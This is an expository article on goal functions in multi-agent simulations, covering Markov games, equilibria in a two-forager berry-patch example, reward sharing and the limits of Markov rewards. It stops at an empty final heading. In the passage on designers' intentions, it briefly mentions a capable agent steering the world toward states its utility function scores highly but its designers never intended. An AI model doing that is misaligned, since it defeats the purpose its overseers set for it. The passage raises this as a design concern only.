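# Goal functions in multi-agent simulations and the psychology they assume

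## What it means to give a simulated agent a goal

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several agents act in one artificial world. Economists use such models to study markets, biologists to study animals that compete for food, and computer scientists to train programs that must deal with other programs. In many of these models, the modeller gives each agent a goal function, which is a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world. The agent tries to make that number as large as possible. The rule is mathematical, but anyone who uses it to represent a person or an animal also assumes a view of what it is to want something.

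### The parts of the model

Suppose that two agents, Ann and Ben, forage in the same berry patch. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses "agent" for the learner and decision maker and "environment" for everything outside it. The boundary between the two is partly a matter of convention. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) puts the agent inside its environment, as one more object with properties, and defines a state as one combination of the values of all those properties. Garcia's convention suits Ann and Ben because the facts they care about are partly about themselves. A state of their world consists of the number of berries in the patch and the number in each basket.

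An action is something an agent can do in a given state, such as picking a berry or waiting. The next state depends on what both foragers do and usually on chance, since berries ripen and rot. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It covers every state, including those that never occur, so Ann's policy specifies what she would do in a bare patch even if she never encounters one. If Ben's basket has a lid on it, Ann cannot see the whole state, and her policy has to be based on the history of what she has observed and done. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) formally defines both kinds of policy.

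The goal function G_i belongs to agent i. In the berry patch, G_i(s) is the number of berries in i's own basket in state s. Garcia's "utility function" has the same form, with one real number for each state. Other definitions depend on more than the state. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), which brought many-agent models into reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Michael Littman lets the number depend on the state and every agent's action. Garrido-Merchán's one-agent definition uses the state, the agent's action and the next state.

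A simulation runs for many steps, so comparing two policies requires a single number for the whole run. This number, called the return, is the sum of the goal-function values at each step, with the value t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers*, which applies the same mathematics to farming, explains that next year's payoff has no weight in the decision when γ is 0 and weighs as much as this year's when γ is 1. At 0.9, a basket ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as one now. One can read γ as describing how patient Ann is. Littman offers another reading, in which γ is a property of her world, the probability that the game continues after the current move.

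G_Ann counts the whole basket at every step, so a berry that Ann picks early adds to her return for as long as she keeps it. A modeller could instead reward her once for each berry gained and penalise her once for each berry lost. If the basket starts empty and γ is below 1, the return under this scheme is (1 − γ) times the return under G_Ann, so the two schemes rank all policies in the same order.

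With these parts in place, the fixed single-goal model fits on one line:

agent i chooses its policy π_i to maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t G_i(s_t) ]

Here s_t is the state at step t, and E is the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. In Littman's almost identical wording, each agent "attempts to maximize its expected sum of discounted rewards". The Autonomous Agents Research Group, in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, objects that a problem defined this way is incomplete. Ann's expected return also depends on Ben's policy, so nobody can tell whether her policy is best without knowing his. Game theorists usually complete the problem by looking for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

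### Goal, reward, utility, preference

The literature on multi-agent simulations uses four terms for what an agent is after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Ann prefers X to Y". Utility, in its modern sense, is a number that represents preferences, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. A reward is the number that a learning agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate. Goal is the loosest term. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as cognitive states that combine with knowledge of the world to direct behaviour, and reinforcement learning represents such a state with a reward function.

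Writers use the terms "utility function" and "reward function" loosely. Garcia treats them as synonyms, which is harmless for many purposes, but the two terms have different starting points. Garrido-Merchán notes that Osborne and Rubinstein's graduate textbook of game theory begins with preferences and introduces the payoff function only to represent them. A modeller who starts by writing down G_Ann has already assumed that numbers can represent Ann's preferences.

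### Where the model comes from

Until around 1900 most economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto with breaking from this view. Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should use rankings instead. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, reintroduced magnitudes, but they took preference as the basic notion and constructed the utility function to reflect it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, its choices maximise the expected value of some numerical function. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, uses this theorem as the basis for the single reward function of present-day learning agents.

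In *Stochastic Games* (1953), the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced games in which the world changes as the players act. Play moves from state to state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the players' choices. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley covered only games with two players whose payoffs are exactly opposed, a finite number of states, and some chance of ending at every step (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). That chance of ending acts as a discount factor.

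Four decades later, reinforcement learning still relied on the Markov decision process, which has one agent and treats any others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman replaced this with what he called Markov games, which are Shapley's stochastic games under another name, and tested them on a toy version of soccer played on a four-by-five grid. Some of his learners ignored the opponent's choices, while others prepared for the worst the opponent could do. After a million steps of training, he froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The policies that ignored the opponent's choices never scored against their challengers, because a defender can block a predictable attacker forever. The policies that prepared for the worst won 35 and 37.5 per cent of their games. Littman recounts in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he learned only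 afterwards of the older name, and of results from 1953 that predate the Markov decision process itself (1957).

Social scientists meanwhile built artificial societies with much less mathematics. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces this line through Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model and Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. Schelling's agents are marks of two kinds on a grid, and each decides whether to move by looking at its nearest neighbours. They don't compute a return or search for a best policy. A modeller in this tradition might write Ann as a single instruction: go to the nearest bush with berries and pick it clean. Her basket would fill even though the program contained no G_Ann. Sometimes she would behave just like an agent that maximises G_Ann. But in a patch that regrows only while some berries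 remain, a patient maximiser foraging alone would leave a few, while the rule-follower would strip the bushes.

### Five assumptions in one formula

When agent i stands for a person, instructing it to maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t G_i(s_t) ] assumes five things about that person's psychology.

The goal function G takes only a state as input, so ten berries that Ann picked score the same as ten she stole from Ben, unless the state records where they came from. Separating the state, which holds the facts, from the function that evaluates them is itself a choice. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) connects this separation with Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought", and proposes instead that an agent's goals help determine which states it tells apart in the first place. For example, Ann might sort bushes by whether they have berries when she is hungry and by how much shelter they give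 when she is tired.

*All wants fit on one scale.* G returns a single real number. If Ann also wants rest, the modeller must decide how many berries an hour of it is worth. In reinforcement learning, the general form of this assumption is the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues (2022) work out the conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that these conditions are always appropriate, and ask what currency one would use to compare a walk on the beach with eating breakfast.

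*The goal does not change.* The formula has a t on the state and the discount factor but not on G. Ann may act differently at dusk than at noon because the patch and her basket have changed, but she still wants the same thing. Abel and Ho remark that goals are "typically taken as fixed". Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, notes, by contrast, that people are good at making up new objectives on the fly, and proposes a higher-order function that an agent uses to select its goals. That higher-order function is itself something like a fixed objective.

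*The agent maximises.* The formula specifies the best policy, whereas a forager might go home once the basket is full enough. How strong this assumption is depends on how the modeller uses it. Sutton and Barto, whom Abel and colleagues quote, claim only that a learning agent always tries to increase its reward, and allow that it may never reach the maximum. That is a mild assumption, but a modeller who computes an equilibrium and offers it as a forecast has to assume that the agents do reach the maximum.

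*Each agent has its own goal*, as the subscript i indicates. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *Multiagent Framework* lists this among the premises of the subject, saying that each agent has its own utility and acts to maximise it. Agents need not be selfish, since a modeller can make G_Ann count Ben's berries as well as Ann's, and in a fully cooperative model all agents share one function. But the modeller fixes G_Ann before the run begins, so Ben can change what Ann gets and which actions best serve her goal, but not what she wants.

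### Claims, simplifications and designs

Modellers intend these assumptions in different ways, and many arguments about goal functions go wrong because the critic interprets an assumption in a way the modeller did not intend.

Some modellers mean goal functions as claims about minds, so that something in a human forager's head works roughly as G_Ann does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists in the 1930s still took preferences to be real mental evaluations, until Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define them by choice and drop the mental states. Philosophers still disagree over whether the economists' "preference" is the everyday mental notion or a separate theoretical concept. A modeller who sides with Samuelson has an as-if model, in which Ann behaves as though she were maximising something, whatever goes on in her head. Experiments on how people deliberate bear on the claim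 about minds but not on the as-if model, which can be tested only against what people choose.

Other modellers know that foragers are more complicated and leave the complications out on purpose. Xue and colleagues describe this attitude among builders of artificial societies, who speak of the KISS principle ("Keep It Simple and Stupid") and treat a small model as a tool for thinking. Schelling set his agents' preferences without drawing on psychological theory or data. His agents follow rules, but someone who simplifies with a goal function can defend the choice in the same way. A critic then has to show that the differences between people and the model affect the result. Suppose real foragers tire of berries by mid-afternoon. If adding this to the simulation doesn't change how fast the patch is stripped, leaving it out did no harm.

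For an engineer who builds agents, a goal function is a design choice. In Littman's definition, the reward function "specifies the agent's task". He chose to make a goal in his soccer game worth one point, so evidence about real footballers could not prove him wrong. A designer's main worry is that the function fails to capture what the designer wanted. Garcia describes this as a gap between two functions on the same states, the agent's utility u(s) and an "intention function" i(s) that measures how well a state matches the designers' intentions. A capable agent may steer the world into a state where u is high and i is extremely low. This objection would hold even if goal functions described human motivation perfectly, so it is not evidence that they describe it badly.

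In practice, papers mix these uses, sometimes within a few lines. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* calls it safe to assume that an intelligent entity will always choose the action with the highest expected utility. It then says that real decision-makers can violate the conditions behind this assumption, and that these conditions serve as axioms of rational decision making. The passage moves from a prediction about behaviour, which experiments can refute, to a definition of rational choice, which they cannot.

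## How several goal functions act on one shared world

Neither Ann's goal function nor Ben's includes the other agent. If they foraged in separate patches, a modeller could treat each as a one-agent problem. They affect each other only because they pick from the same bushes, so any conflict between them comes from the world they share as much as from what they want.

### One step of a Markov game

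The standard way to write this down is the Markov game, a list (mathematicians say "tuple") of six things:

(N, S, {A_i}, T, {G_i}, γ)

N is the set of agents, S the set of states, and A_i the set of actions open to agent i. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the combination of actions the agents take. Each agent has its own goal function G_i, and all agents use the same discount factor γ. Garrido-Merchán adds a seventh item, the probability of each starting state, and notes that with only one agent in N the game is a Markov decision process.

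Suppose the patch holds four berries in the morning. Both foragers look at it, and each then chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to be restrained and pick one berry or to be greedy and try for three. The program combines the two choices into a joint action and applies T. If both are restrained, each gets one berry, and the remaining two grow back to four overnight. If only Ann is greedy, she gets three and Ben gets one. If both are greedy, they try to take six berries from a patch of four, so the modeller has to include a sharing rule in T, which here gives them two each. Greed by either forager therefore strips the patch, which never recovers. This T involves no chance, but in a patch with bad weather the program would draw the next state at random. Finally, G_Ann and G_Ben each score the result, and the next day begins.

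To keep the sums short, the goal functions here use the equivalent scheme in which each berry scores one point on the day it is picked and nothing afterwards.

The conflict arises from T. If the patch offered a hundred berries every morning, regardless of what happened the day before, the same two goal functions would produce no conflict.

### Best responses and equilibria

Ann's best policy depends on Ben's. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and Ben is always restrained. If Ann is always restrained too, she gets one berry a day for ever, and her return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If she is greedy on the first day, she gets three berries and then nothing, so her return is 3. If she is restrained for a while and then turns greedy, her return is a weighted average of 10 and 3, which is less than 10. Restraint therefore has the highest expected return against Ben's policy, which makes it Ann's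 best response.

If Ben is greedy, the patch will be bare tomorrow whatever Ann does. She can have two berries by being greedy or one by being restrained, so her best response is greed. These are the returns at γ = 0.9, with Ann's first:

| | Ben restrained | Ben greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann restrained** | 10, 10 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann greedy** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In an equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the others'. Lasting restraint by both foragers is an equilibrium, and so is joint greed. Both foragers prefer lasting restraint, which returns 10, but if both are greedy and Ann alone switches to restraint, her return falls from 2 to 1. The goal functions, the transition function and γ are the same in both equilibria, so specifying them doesn't determine what the agents will do.

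How much Ann must trust Ben before she risks restraint depends on what she is unsure about. Suppose he is either always restrained or always greedy, and she doesn't know which. Restraint gains her 7 if he is restrained (10 instead of 3) and loses her 1 if he is greedy (1 instead of 2), so it is her better choice if the chance that he is restrained exceeds one in eight. Suppose instead that Ben decides anew each morning and is restrained with probability p. Then the patch is unlikely to last, and restraint is her better choice only if p is above about 0.7.

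Patience matters as well. For any γ, lasting restraint by both returns 1/(1 − γ) to each, while lone greed returns 3. Restraint is a best response to restraint when

1/(1 − γ) ≥ 3, which means γ ≥ 2/3.

At γ = 0.6, restraint returns only 2.5, so greed returns more whatever Ben does, and joint greed is the only equilibrium. If one pair of foragers strips its patch and another preserves its own, the two pairs could still have identical goal functions. They might differ only in γ, or have the same γ and be in different equilibria. An observer who concluded that the first pair cared more about berries could therefore be wrong.

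Greedy agents in the berry patch also hurt themselves, because a bare patch feeds nobody. In many other games, the agents have to punish each other, which requires memory. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Every round starts from the same state, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot respond to an earlier defection, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium among such policies. "Grim trigger" cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Two players using it can sustain cooperation if the discount factor γ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, punishes for only one round and needs a γ of at least 2/3.

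The folk theorem generalises the point. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can result from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Garrido-Merchán concludes that saying agents "reached an equilibrium" of this repeated game conveys almost nothing. An experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured only the threshold of 1/2, and nothing about the learning algorithm.

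### Shared, opposed and mixed goals

When all agents have the same goal function, "best" has a single meaning, and one controller who chose everybody's actions would face an ordinary one-agent problem. Agents who choose separately can still do badly. Garrido-Merchán works through an example in which two agents each pick one of three actions and always receive the same payoff. If their choices match, they get 10 for the first action, 6 for the second and 4 for the third. If one picks the first and the other the second, both lose 20, and any other mismatch gives them 0. An agent whose partner is still trying actions at random can expect −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third, so it learns to pick the third, and so does its partner. They end up with 4 when they could have had 10, although their interests never conflicted.

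When two agents have exactly opposed goals, one agent's gain is the other's loss. Shapley solved this case in 1953. There may be several equilibria, but they all give each agent the same return. Each agent can guarantee itself that return against any opponent, though it may have to randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time.

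All other cases, including the berry patch, are mixed, meaning that the agents' interests partly conflict and partly align. Once somebody is greedy, the foragers take exactly four berries between them, so Ann can get more only if Ben gets less. But both gain if the patch survives. Most models of markets and social life are mixed in this way, and in them, which equilibrium the agents reach can matter as much as their goals.

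### When agents see only part of the world

So far both foragers have seen the whole state. A partially observable stochastic game adds to the tuple a set of possible observations for each agent and a rule that gives the probability of each observation. As with the lid on Ben's basket, each agent's policy then depends on its history. (When all agents share one goal function, the planning literature calls the same model a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.)

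A lone agent that sees only part of the world can condense its history into a belief, a probability for each possible state, without losing anything it needs to choose well. With two agents, Ann and Ben, this no longer works. To predict what Ben will do, Ann needs to know what he has seen, and what he does may depend on what he thinks she has seen. In general, no finite summary of her own history is enough for her to choose well.

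Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which agents who share a goal may still be unable to benefit from what they know. A victim is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, then choose a door to enter. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If choosing different doors scores −20, following the signals gives an expected score of −0.4, so the rescuers do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, which gives 0. If choosing different doors scores only −2, following the signals gives 5.36. The rescuers share a goal and have equally accurate signals in both versions. Ignoring the signals is the best they can do when the penalty is high, though a modeller might mistake this for a failure to learn.

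### Adding up different agents' scores

If a modeller multiplies G_Ann by ten, all of Ann's possible returns become ten times as large. For any given policy of Ben's, her own policies rank as they did before, so her best responses and the equilibria don't change. Adding a constant to the score of every state also makes no difference, as long as the run never ends, because it changes the return of every policy by the same amount. Nobody could therefore discover the size of the numbers in G_Ann by watching what she does.

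Multiplying one agent's goal function by a constant does matter when someone adds the agents' returns to judge which outcome is best for the group. At γ = 0.6, lasting restraint returns 2.5 to each forager, a total of 5. If Ann alone is greedy, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, so restraint looks better for the pair. With G_Ann multiplied by ten, the totals become 27.5 and 31, so it now appears better for the group if Ann strips the patch, even though neither forager behaves differently.

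Harsanyi's dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) states that utilities can be added only if they are in the same units. Checking this requires comparing how much one person gains or loses with how much another does. Adding utilities requires only these comparisons, whereas the philosopher John Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off requires comparing how well off people are overall.

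Many economists, following Lionel Robbins in the 1930s, have denied that such comparisons mean anything, since people have direct access only to their own minds. Harsanyi replies that everybody makes these comparisons, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. If psychological laws connect these causes with satisfaction, a single function gives anyone's utility from their circumstances and characteristics. We know this function only roughly and will often misjudge other people, but Harsanyi argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He concedes that some comparisons may be impossible, such as those that depend on how much admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it.

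The argument helps a modeller less than it helps someone deciding which friend should get a concert ticket. How much a real friend would enjoy the concert is a fact, which the giver can estimate well or badly. But if a simulated Ann has no inner life beyond G_Ann, there is no further fact about how much a berry means to her. A modeller who adds G_Ann to G_Ben assumes that a berry counts equally for both. The assumption may be sensible, but it cannot be derived from the model.

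Some ways of judging outcomes avoid the problem of units. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement, and picks the outcome with the largest product. Multiplying G_Ann by ten multiplies every product by ten, so their order stays the same. But the rule has odd effects. Garrido-Merchán applies it to two agents dividing a pie. One agent's utility is its share, while the other dislikes risk and its utility is the square root of its share. The rule gives two thirds of the pie to the agent who doesn't mind risk.

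### Treating the other agents as part of the environment

A common shortcut is to give every agent a one-agent learning program and let it treat the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán explains when this is justified. Suppose Ben's policy is fixed, so that he always chooses with the same probabilities in a given state. For each action Ann might take, we can average T and her score over the actions Ben might take. This gives a Markov decision process for Ann alone, and its optimal policy is her best response to Ben. If Ben's policy relies on memory, as tit-for-tat does, the method still works if the state includes the contents of his memory. If Ann can't observe them, she has a one-agent problem with partial observation.

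The reduction fails when Ben is learning too, because the averages then change as he learns. Suppose γ is 0.9 and both foragers begin by choosing at random, over many runs that each start with a full patch. While Ben is restrained on half the days, Ann gets 2.5 from greed and only about 1.8 from restraint, so she learns to be greedy, and Ben does too for the same reason. Each has learned the best response to a partner who chooses at random, which neither does any longer, and they settle into the equilibrium that returns 2 when they could have had 10.

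Garrido-Merchán adds that an agent's stored experience comes from a time when the others behaved differently, and that the values it learns are averages over changing opponents, so they aren't correct for any fixed game. The agents may also never settle. In one calculation, two agents play rock-paper-scissors and gradually shift towards the moves that have paid best. Over 2,000 steps they move away from the equilibrium, and one player's probability of choosing rock falls from 0.4 to 0.138. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that if agents adjust smoothly to current play, without memory and without knowing each other's payoffs, no single learning rule leads to equilibrium in every game. Rules that use memory and randomness can do better.

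When learners do settle, the way they learn can determine which equilibrium they reach. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets 1, and one who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Garrido-Merchán calculates that, as mistakes become rare, learners who occasionally make them are at the hare equilibrium with probability 0.99995, although both would be better off with the stag. The hare is the safer choice for a hunter who can't rely on the other. The berry patch is similar when γ is between 2/3 and 3/4. Lasting restraint is then an equilibrium and the better one for both foragers, but Ann would do better to be greedy if she thought Ben equally likely to be always restrained or always greedy.

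### Measuring how far goals conflict

Most pairs of goals lie somewhere between identical and exactly opposed, and researchers have tried to measure where. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ask how much of their rewards agents would have to share to remove the conflict between them. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level of a game is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, whatever the others do. At s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, each agent receives an equal share of the total reward, so all the agents have the same goal.

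In the berry patch at γ = 0.6, Ann still gets 2.5 after the exchange if both foragers are restrained. If she alone is greedy, she keeps 3s of her own berries and receives (1 − s) from Ben, for a total of 1 + 2s. So if Ben is restrained, restraint is her best response when s is below 3/4. If Ben is greedy, restraint is her best response only when s is below 1/2, which means his berries count for more with her than her own. A fixed exchange like this has the same effect on behaviour as making the foragers care about each other.

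Willis and colleagues cannot calculate the level for larger games, so they estimate it by training agents. One of their games, Commons Harvest, is much like the berry patch. Seven agents pick apples from six patches, the apples grow back faster when more of them remain, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. The researchers began with one agent and added others, rewarding each only for its own apples. With two to four agents, all five training runs sustained good harvests. With five or more, the harvest collapsed. An agent gets the whole benefit of an apple it picks, but slower regrowth reduces everyone's harvest, so each agent's own share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

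Starting from these selfish policies, the researchers lowered s in steps and trained the agents further at each value. The group collected an average of 295 apples at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the researchers put the self-interest level between those two values. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward gains two fifths as much from another agent's apple as from its own. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, the level was lower, between 0.25 and 0.29. In one run, an agent only cleaned the river and received all its reward from the others' harvests.

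A third game shows how hard it is to judge conflict from goal functions alone. In Externality Mushrooms, a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. Red gives the eater more immediately, but each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow. In the long run, even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green and getting a share when the others do the same. Sharing rewards didn't improve the outcome, and Willis and colleagues concluded that the game was not a social dilemma.

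Their figures depend on the learners as well as the games. "Full cooperation" in Commons Harvest means the best result that seven independent learners achieved, which was less than a single agent collected alone. Agents that had trained alone and had no selfish habits towards others also learned to cooperate at values of s slightly above the estimated level. The method measures success by the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it assumes that an apple is worth the same to each of them.

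*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures conflict across a whole population without simulating any behaviour. Its score is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have incompatible goals on a given topic. The modeller gives each pair of goals a number between 0 (fully compatible) and 1 (mutually exclusive), and can weight it by how much the two agents care about the topic. The overall score is the average over all topics. If k mutually exclusive goals are spread evenly over a large population, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, so it is about 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. The score falls as more agents hold the same goal.

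In one case, the agents are a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. The score is 0.09 for groceries, where all three benefit from a quick and cheap order. It is 0.42 for household goods, because the shopper wants to avoid impulse purchases while the recommendation system's goal is a larger bill. The average is 0.26, but the separate scores are more useful because they show that the same agents can agree about one thing and conflict over another.

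The weakness of this measure is that the modeller has to know beforehand how much the goals conflict. Two agents with the same goal have a conflict of 0 by definition, so if the modeller describes both foragers' goal as "get berries", they count as perfectly aligned even while they strip the patch. If the goals are "berries for Ann" and "berries for Ben", the right number depends on how fast the berries grow back and how patient the foragers are, and the modeller would have to solve the game first to find it. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that their score describes goals at a single moment and leaves out how different goals can support each other.

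An agent's teammates can affect which of its goals are worth pursuing. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) studies an agent paired with an unfamiliar teammate that may share all, some or none of its goals. The agent can achieve some goals alone, while others give a larger reward but need both agents. A goal is worthwhile if it would reward the agent and the agent can either reach it alone or rely on a teammate that shares it. Whether a goal is worthwhile therefore depends on what one agent can do alone in that world, as well as on the agents' goals.

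In one of the two test games, both agents must stand on the same corner of a grid to earn a reward of 1, and each is rewarded only for certain corners. An agent can also go to the centre alone and earn 0.2. In the other game, the agents forage for apples, oranges and plums, and some of the fruit takes two agents to collect. The learning agent receives a slightly noisy signal of what its teammate wants. It can fail by pursuing something that gives it no reward, by waiting for help that will never come, or by working alone when the teammate would have joined in.

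A standard learning algorithm did badly when the two agents had no goals in common. In the corner game it chose correctly less than 30 per cent of the time and usually went to a corner where nobody would join it. Taylor-Davies and colleagues built a learner that learns how to reach each goal by imitating other agents, and separately learns which goal to choose by trial and error. In the foraging game, more than 90 per cent of the goals it pursued were worthwhile, whether the agents' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. It still worked alone too often when cooperation was possible, slightly more often than the methods it outperformed.

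The researchers then tested a component that learns to predict the teammate's next action, which is a way of inferring the teammate's goals from its behaviour. With the usual clear signal of those goals, the component raised the average return in the foraging game by only 5.5 per cent. The gain was 95.2 per cent with a very noisy signal and 142.6 per cent with no signal.

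## What a number attached to each state can and cannot express

A goal function suits the berry patch because berries are all that Ann and Ben want, and the state records how many each of them has. People also want things that are harder to score. Ann might want to eat a varied diet or keep a promise. Whether a goal function can represent such a goal depends largely on what it takes as input.

### States, actions and histories

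A goal function that scores only states can't penalise Ann for running to a bush instead of walking if both lead to the same state, but one that also scores actions, like Littman's, can. To reward her for eating something different from yesterday, the modeller needs either a function that scores histories or a state that records what she ate yesterday.

Scoring actions as well as states is a small change, because a modeller can always record in the state what the agent has just done. Scoring whole histories is a much larger one. It is more flexible than using a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step (the current state, the action and the next state), but it soon becomes unmanageable. If a day in the patch can go in ten different ways, a thirty-day month has 10³⁰ possible histories, and each would need its own number.

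### Goals that no Markov reward fits

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent through Markov rewards alone. One kind of task they considered is a set of acceptable policies. A reward function fits such a task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. They proved that some sets of acceptable policies have no Markov reward function that fits them, and that the same is true of some rankings of policies and of histories.

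A forager's meals are enough to show why. Suppose Ann eats either berries or nuts on Monday and again on Tuesday, and all she wants is to avoid eating the same food twice. The state records only which day it is. Let M_b and M_n be the scores for eating berries and nuts on Monday, and T_b and T_n the scores for Tuesday, with the discount already included. Her four plans have these returns:

| Monday | Tuesday | Return |
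|---|---|---|
| berries | nuts | M_b + T_n |
| nuts | berries | M_n + T_b |
| berries | berries | M_b + T_b |
| nuts | nuts | M_n + T_n |

The two varied plans together score M_b + M_n + T_b + T_n, and so do the two monotonous plans. If both varied plans scored higher than both monotonous ones, their total would be higher too, so no choice of the four numbers can represent Ann's preference for variety. For example, scoring berries 3 and nuts 2 on both days gives 5 for each varied plan but 6 for eating berries twice. The modeller could make one varied plan the best by rewarding berries on Monday and nuts on Tuesday, but then Ann would have to eat them in that order, and starting with nuts would count as a mistake.

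*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains this result with a general rule. A set of policies can be exactly the optimal set only if it can be defined by listing the allowed actions in each state and including every policy that always picks from those lists. In Ann's case, both foods have to be on the list for both days, so the set also includes the monotonous plans. "Always go in the same direction" fails for the same reason, because if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north and turning east halfway.

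Tasks that no reward can express are common among tasks picked at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, though, and a taste for variety is probably better evidence that the problem matters.

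The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that determines whether a fitting reward exists and constructs one if it does. But even when a task has a fitting reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that fits it in both. A modeller who moves Ann to another patch may therefore have to change the numbers in G_Ann, even though Ann still wants the same thing.

Another of their counterexamples is less convincing. In it, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies lead to identical outcomes, so nobody whose goals concern outcomes could prefer one to the other. (People do sometimes care about such things, for example whether a friend would have stolen from them given the chance.)

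### Putting memory into the state

Ann's wish for variety is easy to score if the state records what she ate yesterday. Tuesday then splits into two states, Tuesday after berries and Tuesday after nuts. G_Ann gives 1 for eating nuts after berries or berries after nuts, and 0 for everything else. Both varied plans now return γ, and both monotonous plans return 0.

Modellers can enlarge the state by adding information, so that a fixed goal accounts for behaviour that seemed to need a more complicated one. The methods in *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) all work this way, following a 1996 paper by Bacchus and colleagues. Modellers also add bodily needs or an agent's current goal to the state.

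Adding memory to the state also accommodates some attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann first finds either one berry or none, by luck, and then gets the chance to take a berry. If she dislikes unpredictable totals strongly enough, she will take it only when luck gave her none, so that she always ends up with one. A policy can do this if the state includes her running total. Bowling and colleagues describe a similar case and point out that no policy can do it using the original state alone.

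Storing past events in the state enlarges the state space. Recording yesterday's meal multiplies the number of states by the number of foods. With five foods, recording a week of meals in order multiplies it by 5⁷, or 78,125. But a modeller rarely needs the full record. If Ann cares only how often she has eaten each food since Monday, there are 330 possible tallies at the end of the week.

Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out how far memory can be reduced this way. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step. Under certain conditions, the merged histories form the smallest memory that still allows someone to evaluate plans one step at a time.

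Some goals can be expressed by adding just one number per objective to the state. Suppose Ann discounts food by a factor of 0.9 a day and safety by 0.99, and wants to maximise the sum of the two returns. After ten days, the weight of food relative to safety has fallen to about 39 per cent of its initial value, so her best choice in the same patch depends on how long she has been there. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) handles such cases by adding a running weight for each objective to the state.

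Enlarging the state solves many problems but weakens the theory, because if a modeller can add any memory to the state, the claim that Ann maximises a fixed function of it rules out very little. The claim rules out somewhat more if the modeller has to specify beforehand what Ann remembers.

### Four assumptions behind the numbers

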